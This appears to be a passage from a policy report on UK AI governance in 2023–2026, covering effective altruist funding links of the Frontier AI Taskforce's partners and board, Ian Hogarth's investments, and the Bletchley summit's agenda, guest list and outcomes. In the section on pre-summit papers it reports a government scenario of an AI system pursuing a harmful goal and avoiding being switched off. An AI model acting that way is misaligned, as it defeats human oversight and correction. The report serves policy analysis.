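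The yes-or-no answers in these counts hide large differences. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile account of the movement's influence in America, puts Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND at $25 million, though some of it may have arrived after the Taskforce partnership began. But RAND is an old and very large research organisation that works mainly for the US government, and would survive without Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its income.

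The partners probably influenced the research more than the board did, because they helped to design and run the tests. The director of GCHQ could lend the Taskforce authority and access to secret expertise, but she is unlikely to have tested chatbots herself. The figure for the partners is therefore the better guide to who shaped the technical work, while the board is better evidence of whom the government wanted to consult and to be seen consulting.

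One innocent explanation for the high figure is that few organisations outside the companies knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities in 2023, and Open Philanthropy had been funding this kind of research for years. An official who looked only for competence would have ended up with many of the same names. The critics' best answer is that donors exerted their influence by deciding, years earlier, which AI problems would have trained experts for the government to hire.

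### The two press investigations

Politico published *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* on 14 September 2023, a week after the first progress report. The article covered the partners' funding and reported that Krueger had received about $1 million from sources linked to effective altruism. It also covered Clifford's remarks at the movement's conference in June and the government's denial that he was part of the movement's core.

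Speaking at a conference is weak evidence of affiliation. Clifford's 2021 interview with CLTR's founders about *Future Proof* is a stronger link to these groups, since it means he had known their arguments for two years before he helped to prepare the summit. But he may not have accepted the philosophy behind those arguments, and the government's denial may well have been accurate.

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated the Taskforce in October and published its findings in Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. A longer version from The Citizens itemises the grants that it attributed to Krueger:

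- Open Philanthropy: two grants, of $1,000,000 and $250,000
- Survival and Flourishing Fund: $880,000
- Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the movement: $200,000
- EA Foundation Fund: $10,000

These add up to $2.34 million, more than twice Politico's figure. The funders' pages support two of the grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine learning research, and the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 announcement includes up to $200,000 for his new laboratory.

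The largest grant, of $1 million, is doubtful because no public record of it is known. When Open Philanthropy later gave £5,000 to a researcher working with Krueger, it mentioned only its April 2021 support. There may have been a separate grant through another organisation, or The Citizens may have made a mistake. Without the $1 million, the list comes to $1.34 million, much closer to what Politico reported.

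Byline Times also wrote that Krueger had "personally received" the money, which is wrong for at least the two grants that can be checked. Open Philanthropy's grant went to the University of Cambridge, and the Long-Term Future Fund's was for doctoral students and computing. A reader could easily have thought that Krueger was paid $2.3 million himself. The grants still matter, because research funding can make a scientist's career.

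The findings on Christiano are stronger. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy on technical matters. He was also sharing a home with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The Citizens cites Open Philanthropy's own disclosure for this. By 2023 Karnofsky was an adviser to ARC. The Citizens asked the department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, whose models the Taskforce would test, and received no answer.

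The Taskforce announced its partnership with ARC Evals in the same report that announced Christiano's place on the board. Christiano had co-founded ARC, which ARC Evals was part of, so this looks like a conflict of interest even without the shared home or OpenAI shares. Hogarth did not explain how he had chosen the partners or whether Christiano had stayed out of the decision. ARC Evals was an obvious choice on its merits, so the Taskforce could easily have addressed both points in a sentence.

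The Citizens added that Christiano was a director of Ought, which received $5 million in 2022 from the charitable fund of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange. This confirms that Christiano moved in effective altruist circles, but it is irrelevant to how he advised a government on AI.

The complaint about Bengio mostly concerned his links to companies. Mila had received three grants from Google since 2016, worth $10 million in all, or about four times Open Philanthropy's grant. Bengio had also co-founded Element AI, which was sold to the software company ServiceNow, and he remained a research adviser there. ServiceNow did business with several parts of the UK government. The Citizens asked whether these links had played a role in his appointment, but offered no evidence that they had. Bengio was one of the most cited scientists in his field and had signed the letter calling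 for a pause in training the largest models, which would have gone against Google's interests.

Both publications treated the ties as part of a wider story in which fear of a distant catastrophe was crowding out attention to present harms. Their selection of people was lopsided. The Citizens' longer document has detailed findings on four of the nine people in the count above (Christiano, Clifford, Bengio and Krueger) and none on Gal, the doctor or the three security officials. A reader who knew only this account would not have guessed that national security officials were the largest group on the board.

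### Investments and conflicts of interest

Hogarth had invested in companies that his unit might test or hire. When the UK government announced his appointment in June, it said he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but it did not list the companies.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked Hogarth about this on 12 September. He said he and Munby had gone through every investment he had made and agreed which ones conflicted with the job. He described giving up valuable shares for an unpaid post as "definite lunacy, in some ways", and said he welcomed scrutiny. Stowell thought publishing the details would protect him as much as anybody, and wrote to the department ten days later for more information.

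Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and could not be made public. She was still putting some of them in place four months after Hogarth had started. She offered to discuss the measures in person, and the committee accepted.

The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) says that the private meeting reassured the committee, which saw no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and the later changes in policy. But the committee thought the department had told the public too little, and recommended that anyone in a senior AI post be required to confirm within six months that the agreed measures were complete. For Hogarth, the deadline would have been December 2023.

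*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, eventually named the investments that directly conflicted with his job, in a version dated February 2025. They were in Anthropic, Stability AI and two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He sold at the shares' June 2023 value, so he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies after he took office.

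This strict settlement removed any financial reason for Hogarth to favour Anthropic or put off selling, which addresses the worry most people would have had about the four-month delay. The department could have published that rule in October 2023 without revealing any company's secrets.

Hogarth also owned shares in Faculty. The department considered the company outside the scope of his work, but he sold the shares anyway. In October 2023 the Taskforce gave Faculty a research contract. The declaration does not give the date of the sale, so he may still have held the shares then. If he did, his agreement required him to stay out of the decision. The department's judgement about scope may have made sense in June, but it became hard to justify once the Taskforce was paying Faculty for research.

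Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, his investment firm. He agreed not to take part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope or to share what he learned in government with outside interests. These rules depend heavily on his honesty, as rules on confidential information usually do.

Clifford's position was different because two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in a company he co-founded. The company, Entrepreneur First, backs new technology companies, and Clifford was on sabbatical from it. Hassabis and Suleyman had invested in 2017 and again in a £130 million funding round in 2022. The Citizens called Clifford "deep in Google money", but its evidence concerned the two men's investments rather than Google's, and it found no stake of his in DeepMind.

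Although Clifford would not have profited directly from a decision that helped DeepMind, he had a reason to stay on good terms with people who had financed his company. Hassabis also ran one of the businesses whose cooperation the summit needed. The first progress report said all appointments would follow the department's normal conflict of interest policy. The Citizens asked what this meant in practice, and the department did not reply. Hogarth's arrangements went before a parliamentary committee, but the public learned almost nothing about the board's.

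### Who was missing from the board

The Lords who questioned Hogarth were less worried about effective altruism than journalists were. Baroness Harding noted that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose inquiry laid the basis for Britain's law on fertility treatment, was a philosopher rather than a biologist. Harding thought Hogarth was building a single-discipline team with a narrow focus on national security. She did not raise the concern, suggested by Politico's coverage, that the board was full of people worried about human extinction.

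Hogarth asked for patience because he had been in the job for only eleven weeks. He called it "a sequencing challenge" and said a start-up that tries to do everything at once tends to do nothing. He also cited Stokes-Lampard as an example of a different point of view, because she saw what happened when patients diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. She was a sensible choice, but one doctor could hardly speak for everyone whom AI might affect at work, in court or in a benefits office.

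Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, raised a concern about diversity with Politico. The government responded to this sort of criticism partly through later appointments. In October Hogarth recruited Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were already joining on secondment to develop tests for social effects. These people gave the Taskforce some of the expertise that Harding wanted, but in the second report Hogarth announced none of the further board members he had promised.

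The government had also let the AI Council, an older group of outside expert advisers, lapse in 2023. An MP asked why, and whether any of its members had joined the Taskforce. Scully (2023) replied in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that the members' terms had ended and that the department would set up a wider group of advisers to "expand the diversity of input". He thereby conceded part of the critics' point, although the new group would advise the department on all its work, not only AI.

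Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had served on the council, had convened a group to suggest other projects for the Taskforce, including some with the call centres through which the public deals with government. None of the group's ideas concerned defence. He accepted that security was a real issue but asked why the Ministry of Defence was not handling it. He also warned that a separate central team can absorb new expertise quickly but struggles to spread it to the rest of the organisation.

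Hogarth replied that public services would come later. This was a reasonable choice with a summit seven weeks away, and he could defend it without mentioning longtermism. But it used up scarce time and attention that ministers had promised in April to AI for public services.

### From *Future Proof* into government

At least two of the three people who wrote the AI section of *Future Proof* went on to work with the government. Politico reported on a government secondment for Jess Whittlestone, by then CLTR's head of AI policy. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) round included $75,080 for her to study how short-term and long-term AI policy are connected while she improved her technical skills. In her later work, she often tried to bring together researchers from the two areas.

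Luke Kemp, the CSER affiliate who had co-written *Democratising Risk*, objected to secondments of this kind. They do raise a problem that ordinary hiring avoids, because a secondee usually returns to their old employer knowing more about what officials are planning and whom to call. If that employer is an advocacy group, it gains an advantage over groups that cannot afford to lend anyone. The government also benefits, since it gets expert help quickly and cheaply, and it had little such expertise of its own in 2023.

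Jade Leung was on CLTR's board when *Future Proof* came out, and at OpenAI she worked on the regulation of frontier models and on safety rules for future systems. She joined the Taskforce in October 2023. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, shows that she was promoted to chief technology officer later, although TIME's account implies that she joined in that post. By the time of the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, she was both chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

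In 2021 Leung had helped to recommend that the government track progress in AI and bring in technical experts. She was now one of those experts, with authority over how the government did the tracking. This is the clearest case of a *Future Proof* contributor gaining power over a policy that the report had proposed. Her appointment is also hard to attribute to any one network. People worried about effective altruism would point to her time at CLTR, and those worried about the companies would point to OpenAI, but a minister who wanted someone with an understanding of both frontier models and regulation would have had very few other candidates.

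## The agenda and guest list of the Bletchley summit

On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Companies, researchers and a few campaigners also attended the two-day summit. Earlier that week, unions, charities and academics had told Sunak that he was holding a closed meeting about remote dangers. They were right that the guest list had large gaps, since it included no trade unions. The discussions covered present harms more than these critics had expected, but nearly all the firm commitments concerned the most advanced models.

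### Why officials kept the agenda narrow

Matt Clifford prepared the summit with Jonathan Black, an experienced government negotiator. As the prime minister's representatives, they began talks with other governments and the leading AI companies in early September. On 4 September the government published five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI
- a process for international cooperation on them
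- safety measures for individual organisations to take
- joint research, including on how to test models
- examples of how safe AI could do good around the world

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's public introduction to the event, says the scope covered frontier AI and a few narrow systems that might also be dangerous. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones in use. Officials chose to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as a terrorist getting a model's help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting as people intend.

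This definition was wider than the Frontier Model Forum's, which critics had attacked that summer. The Forum, the companies' industry body, had used "frontier" only for models that exceed the best existing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who in July called "frontier" "an undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of regulation. By including models that match the best, officials brought GPT-4 and its rivals into the discussion. The target still moves, as Strait said, because a model drops out of the category once competitors overtake it, even if millions of people still use it.

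Officials left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other bodies. They said the summit should not duplicate work already under way at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and in Britain through the white paper. This argument was fair internationally, since the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights and governments had nothing comparable for loss of control. It was weaker domestically, because ministers had left these harms to existing regulators and were not planning a new law.

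The organisers also wanted a small meeting. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford wrote that about 100 people would attend because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused. In the end, about 150 came.

### The papers published beforehand

The UK government published three papers on AI risk in the week before the summit. Its press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, describes one as a security report that draws on intelligence assessments. The other two, a discussion paper and a report from the Government Office for Science, include the names of people officials consulted.

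The UK government's discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, divided the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It began with societal harms, which the government had left out of the summit's focus, and covered false information, job losses and bias at length. It also warned that a few companies might come to dominate the market. It described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust that would permanently deny people the benefits of AI. Anyone convinced that AI might end humanity would be unlikely to describe the main risk that way. The paper cited surveys in which the median researcher gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035, but added that many researchers, if not most, did not expect it within twenty years.

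Eight experts reviewed the discussion paper. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were already on the Taskforce's advisory board. The other six were Sara Hooker, Arvind Narayanan, William Isaac, Irene Solaiman, Alexander Babuta and John McDermid. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The reviewers only commented on the text, and officials made clear that it did not represent the reviewers' views. Still, the choice of panel suggests that officials wanted to hear from more than one side.

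The second UK government paper, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, thanks 50 people by name. Fifteen worked for technology companies, counting those who also had university posts, and seven of the fifteen were at Google DeepMind. Only four came from the research centres discussed here or from similar groups: Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, Anton Korinek, who led GovAI's work on economics, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research. Nobody from CLTR was listed. Jack Stilgoe, who had raised concerns about the Taskforce's lack of diversity, also contributed. Judging by these numbers, the companies had a much better chance to shape the paper than the longtermist centres did.

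The Office for Science described a "loud and contentious debate" about existential risk. Its officials saw too little evidence to rule the danger out, but added that many experts considered it very unlikely. They set out three ways it might happen. An AI system might pursue a harmful goal and avoid being switched off. One company's model might come to run many important systems and then fail. Or people might gradually hand over so much control to systems they did not understand that they could no longer manage without them.

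The same officials wrote that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". They expected work on today's harms to also help prepare for some later ones. The unions and charities made almost the same argument in their letter to Sunak a few days later.

### The roundtables

The summit had eight roundtables on the first day, four on risks and four on what different groups should do about them. It had three more on the second day. The UK government published short notes on each roundtable in two documents, one for each day, both titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

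| Subject | Chair | One of the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The latest models make attacks slightly easier for unskilled people |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after an open release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk, but future ones might |
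| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Governments should apply existing rules better and involve citizens |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, UK science secretary | Company policies do not replace regulation |
| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can encourage innovation |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate research and share the benefits of AI |
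| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Companies should have to prove that their models are safe |
| Priorities to 2028 | Oliver Dowden, UK deputy prime minister | Governments should invest in skills and public trust |
| Next steps on risks | Michelle Donelan | Disinformation in elections needs rapid action |
| Next steps on opportunities | James Cleverly, UK foreign secretary, and Donelan | AI already helps with fraud, translation and diagnosis |

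Nobody from a company chaired a session, and neither did anyone from CLTR or GovAI.

Champagne's group thought the companies had made a start on safeguards but that governments needed to act too, especially on testing. Yi Zeng's group warned against using the promised benefits of AI as a reason to rush safety tests. It acknowledged that open models help researchers, so it asked for more discussion of open release instead of recommending a ban.

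Participants in the session on loss of control agreed that current systems are fairly easy to control because they need human prompting and plan badly. They suggested that governments might restrict some frontier development or even pause it, which went far beyond anything Sunak had proposed. The published note on existential risk repeats the Office for Science's phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" almost word for word. Officials therefore probably brought this conclusion to the meeting or added it when they wrote the notes.

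Schaake's session was the main forum for subjects that officials had left out of the summit's focus. Its brief covered crime, online safety, elections and global inequality. Participants concluded that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy", as well as to human rights and equality, applying the language of the extinction debate to harms that people were already suffering. They wanted technical tests to measure social effects as well, and they wanted young people and other citizens to sit on government advisory boards.

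Donelan's group said that AI developers must improve their safety policies in "months, not years", and that governments still needed to set standards and regulate. This was awkward for Donelan, since her government had no plans to legislate. Finlay's group mentioned product safety law as an example of regulation that encourages innovation. Cuéllar's group wanted international projects to narrow global inequalities. McLean's scientists were the most blunt, saying that "current models are not the answer" and asking for new designs that are safe from the start, with off switches that nobody can remove. They also worried about how few people design and evaluate these systems.

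On the second day, much of Donelan's session on risks was about deepfakes and disinformation, because many countries had elections due in 2024. The two sessions led by Dowden and Cleverly were mostly about the benefits of AI. Delegates discussed present harms at length over the summit, although three of the four sessions on specific risks were about misuse, sudden advances and loss of control.

The notes do not identify speakers, so readers cannot tell whether a campaigner, a minister or a company executive made a particular point.

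### Who was on the guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list has 120 entries, not counting Britain itself. It lists 27 governments, seven multilateral organisations such as the UN and the OECD, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 entries under "academia and civil society". It does not name the people each organisation sent.

Between seven and 11 of those 46 organisations had funding links to effective altruism, depending on the rule for counting them. The strictest rule includes only organisations with a known grant from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or one of the movement's own funds. Seven qualify: the Alignment Research Center, the Center for AI Safety, CLTR, GovAI, the Collective Intelligence Project, RAND and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. A wider rule adds two bodies that give out money themselves, Open Philanthropy and the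 Future of Life Institute. The widest also counts universities where a centre had such a grant, which adds Oxford (for FHI) and Berkeley (for its Center for Human-Compatible AI).

| Type of organisation | On the list | Strict rule | Wider rule | Widest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and their departments | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Academies, research institutes and public research bodies | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
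| Think tanks, campaign groups and similar | 18 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

The totals range from 15% to 24% of the 46. These are minimums, because some of the other universities and think tanks may also have received grants.

The network had eight of the eighteen places that went to think tanks and campaign groups, more than any other camp, although it was a minority at the summit as a whole. Think tanks and campaign groups are the organisations most likely to arrive with a policy they want governments to adopt. Five of the eighteen work mainly on rights, bias or corporate power: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Mozilla Foundation.

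Scarce expertise explains much of this, as it does the Taskforce's choice of partners. It explains the invitation to Open Philanthropy less well, since Open Philanthropy is mainly a funder. But governments often want donors at a summit, and the list also included the Omidyar Group, another technology billionaire's organisation.

Among the research centres behind *Future Proof*, CLTR and GovAI had their own places on the guest list. FHI could have attended only under Oxford's entry, and neither CSER nor the University of Cambridge was listed.

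Officials invited several of the government's sharpest critics, including AI Now, which studies the power of technology companies, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The guest list was therefore not limited to people worried about extinction. But it included no unions, consumer organisations, children's organisations or general human rights charities such as Amnesty or Liberty. The closest to a human rights charity was the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an official body. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of expert views, the technology writer Stephanie Hare called civil society "noticeably absent" and argued that the preparatory events could not make up for the lack of unions, children's groups and environmental groups. Her wording was too strong for a list with this many non-profits, but she was right about which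 groups were missing.

Companies took a third of the 120 places. Half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). This somewhat undercut Sunak's hope of making Britain the home of AI safety. Executives of mid-sized listed companies complained to reporters that they had no way to take part. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that invitations went only to companies with the largest AI models. That can't be quite right, because Faculty, Graphcore, the defence company Helsing and the cybersecurity company Darktrace had places, and none was a leading developer of large models.

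### What came out of the summit

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, gave more weight to present harms than British officials had when they set the summit's scope. The signatory governments recognised that organisations already use AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the problems that needed attention, called all of these issues "critically important" and said that addressing them was urgent.

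The Declaration still keeps the division of labour that officials had proposed. The signatories welcomed the work of existing forums on everyday harms and set a joint agenda for frontier AI, covering shared scientific evidence, national policies based on risk, and better tools for testing. They described deeper understanding of frontier risks as "especially urgent". Campaigners could cite the Declaration in support of action on biased hiring software, but it contains no new government commitments on the issue.

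The Declaration contains little longtermist language. It refers once to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and never uses the words "existential" or "extinction".

Ten governments and the European Union reached a separate agreement on testing with ten companies or parts of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments would arrange tests of new models for dangers to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Companies would still have to do their own tests. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested their safety. His claim left out ARC Evals' earlier tests, but governments had done very little testing.

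The agreement had no legal force. Governments promised to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and Axios noted that it was unclear which models they would test or when. President Biden's order to American developers, issued the same week, was more specific.

Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute as Britain's contribution. The institute's brief was wider than the summit's, since it was also meant to examine social harms such as bias and misinformation.

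The countries at the summit also agreed to support an international report on the science of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) statement. Bengio would lead the writing, and each country would nominate an expert to advise him. Sunak compared the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments a common account of the evidence. This may have been the summit's most sensible result, because the preparatory papers had shown how little the experts agreed on, and governments with very different policies could all use a shared summary of what was known.

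The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) listed bolder ideas for later meetings. Some participants wanted to write the voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, or start testing it during training. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, which had little to do with the summit's stated focus on frontier risks.

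### The open letter

Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the letter of 30 October to Sunak with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, by the group's spokesman Cantwell-Corn (2023), includes long extracts from the letter. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" too concerned with speculation about "remote 'existential risks'". The harms they considered more pressing included workers being fired by algorithm, people being unfairly profiled for loans because of their postcode, police surveillance, and large technology companies squeezing out artists and small businesses.

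The number of organisations that signed the letter is uncertain. Cantwell-Corn wrote at one point that more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners" had signed, and at another that more than 100 civil society organisations had, a claim Computer Weekly repeated. The signatories included academics and other individuals, so the number of organisations could be below 100. This hardly affects the letter's significance, since the main British, American and international union federations signed it, and they represent tens of millions of workers.

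Cantwell-Corn named eighteen of the signatories, and only two of them, Mozilla and AI Now, also appear on the official guest list. Their signatures show that being invited did not stop them from speaking out. Axios reported that some of the civil society groups that attended issued their own statement asking governments to put "well established harms" first.

The signatories accused large companies of building risky systems and then trying to write the rules for them. The extracts never mention effective altruism or longtermism. Kate Bell of the TUC said the future of AI should not be left to "tech bros and politicians". Journalists who investigated the Taskforce had blamed a network of donors and researchers, but the unions mostly blamed the industry. The guest list fits the unions' account better, since companies had 40 places and organisations linked to effective altruism had around ten.

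### The government's replies

Byline Times (2023) complained nine days before the summit that the public had no clear list of attendees, exact agenda or expected results. The surviving version of the government's published guest list dates from the day before the summit opened, when it was too late to do much about the gaps.

Officials replied that they had consulted widely. The UK government's summary of the preparations in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) records 24 events with hundreds of participants, including academics, charities and businesses. Participants raised many of the letter's concerns, such as discrimination and job losses. Some warned that complicated rules could favour the technology giants and lead to regulatory capture.

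The dates weaken this reply. Officials had promised that four official workshops would directly inform the planning. But they set the objectives in early September and published the programme on 16 October, and two of the workshops took place after that. Participants at the Royal Society's event on 25 October could still influence what ministers said, but not which sessions the summit had. Public consultation also differs from taking part in the discussions, because officials decide afterwards which comments to pass on.

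The government's better reply is that the discussions went beyond the summit's scope. According to the chair's summary, participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy as frontier risks. But ministers later told Parliament that attendees had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

### Kamala Harris and the meaning of safety

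Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, challenged the narrow agenda from a stronger position than the unions. In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened, she argued that AI safety should cover the full range of harms. She did not deny that AI might endanger humanity, but she asked whether the harm was not also existential for an elderly man who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

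Some of this is wordplay, because losing health cover and human extinction are different problems with different solutions. A test of whether a model helps people make bioweapons will not detect bias in a benefits system. But Harris was right about priorities. If governments use "AI safety" only for future catastrophes, AI safety budgets and summits will focus on those catastrophes, and people with other complaints about AI will have to raise them elsewhere.

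Her speech also gave the critics the support of a powerful government, which the open letter could not provide. The United States still joined the Declaration and the testing agreement, so the disagreement with Sunak was about emphasis rather than whether frontier risks were real.

### Did a narrow agenda bring China in?

Supporters of the narrow agenda argue that it made agreement with China possible. Neither the Chinese nor the US government wants terrorists to use a chatbot to help build a pathogen, but the two would have quickly quarrelled at a summit about surveillance or free expression. On this view, Sunak accepted a narrower agenda so that the two leading AI powers would sign the same document.

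The argument is plausible, but the Declaration counts against its strongest version. China accepted a text that mentions human rights, privacy, fairness and bias, so general statements about present harms were evidently no obstacle. A specific promise, such as restricting police use of facial recognition, would probably have been one, but Sunak could have added sessions on jobs or consumer protection without asking Beijing for such promises.

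China's participation was also limited. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list, but neither they nor the Chinese government joined the testing agreement, which Sunak described as one between "like-minded" governments and companies. The narrow agenda was not enough to secure China's cooperation on letting officials examine models.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published soon after the summit by the American think tank CSIS, concluded that the event had pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate and caused controversy, but had also contributed substantively to the global governance of AI.

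### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Safety was still the main subject, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, but the hosts gave innovation and inclusion more prominence. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety plans for their most advanced models. Fewer governments took part than at Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists twenty, including the two hosts. Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia attended Bletchley but are not on the list. It also lists three multilateral organisations, down from seven.

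On the eve of the Seoul meeting, the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) reported that twenty-five AI experts had warned in the journal *Science* that progress since Bletchley was insufficient. Unlike the unions, which had objected that the summit concentrated on the wrong dangers, these experts accepted the choice of dangers and objected that governments had done too little about them.

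France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety" from the title. The programme gave much more space to jobs, culture, the environment and public-interest AI, which was closer to what the open letter had requested. China was among about sixty signatories of the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government said the statement was too vague on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

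The Paris summit offers mixed evidence on whether Bletchley needed a narrow agenda. China signed the broad Paris statement, so its agreement did not depend on a narrow agenda, but the leading Western AI powers did not sign. The change of US president contributed a lot to that, so the result doesn't prove that a broader Bletchley would have failed in 2023. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called Paris a "missed opportunity", the phrase unions had used about Bletchley, because he thought it had paid too little attention to the risks of advanced AI.

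India named its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. Developing countries had more reason to care about this agenda than about the behaviour of models that only a few American and Chinese companies could build. Safety was now only one of many subjects on the programme.

Bletchley began a series of summits on extreme risk, but later hosts changed the subject within fifteen months. Its institutions have lasted better. Bengio's team published its first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, and as of 2026 the British institute still tests new models. The testing agreement is the hardest result to defend, because governments left it voluntary and never settled which models companies would have to submit and when, a question Axios had raised in the first week.

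## Academic and parliamentary criticism of a narrow network

Critics of the AI safety field often make four complaints together: that its researchers are insular, that its ideas trace back to eugenics, that it serves AI companies, and that it draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one without accepting the others. Luke Kemp, for example, has criticised the study of existential risk since 2021 and still works on how societies collapse. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee took up the complaints about serving AI companies and drawing attention away from present harms, and ministers had to respond.

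### How the field judges evidence

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set out the complaint about insularity in detail. They studied how the field's "epistemic culture" (its habits for producing knowledge and deciding which claims to believe) forms through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, whose recruitment and research support each other.

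One paper begins with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and decides to spend her career reducing those dangers. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the community's forums in her spare time. Although nothing in this story is sinister, she gets her reading, her career advice and her view of the evidence from people who already agree with one another, and she may never have to defend their basic assumptions to anyone who doubts them.

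This is a particular problem for forecasts that nobody can check against past cases, such as Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate. Readers judge such forecasts partly by how sensible the forecaster seems, and they tend to find forecasters who share their outlook sensible.

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's minds about AI. Few fields offer their critics that much money, so the offer is evidence that the network was open to criticism. It also supports the charge of narrowness, because the staff would have decided for themselves whether an argument had changed their minds. The fund collapsed with FTX before it could award the main prizes.

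Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers who focus on present harms, so their work cannot show that AI safety is more insular than AI ethics or any other field with its own meetings and job market. When someone posted the abstract on LessWrong, one of the AI safety community's main forums, it drew three short comments. One reader couldn't find the main point and another wanted better formatting, but nobody discussed whether the argument was right. Three comments prove very little, though the lack of engagement fits the critics' description of an insular community.

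The paper also does not measure influence on British policy. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community will keep contributing to debates about AI because its members work throughout technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Jade Leung's path from CLTR's board and OpenAI into government fits that description. However, contributing to a debate does not guarantee a change in policy. In 2023 CLTR briefed the prime minister's advisers on frontier AI, but it failed to get AI listed among the acute risks in the national register. A map of personal connections would not distinguish between these outcomes. To show that the network caused a decision, a researcher would have to trace a proposal through drafts and meetings and work out what officials would have done without the network.

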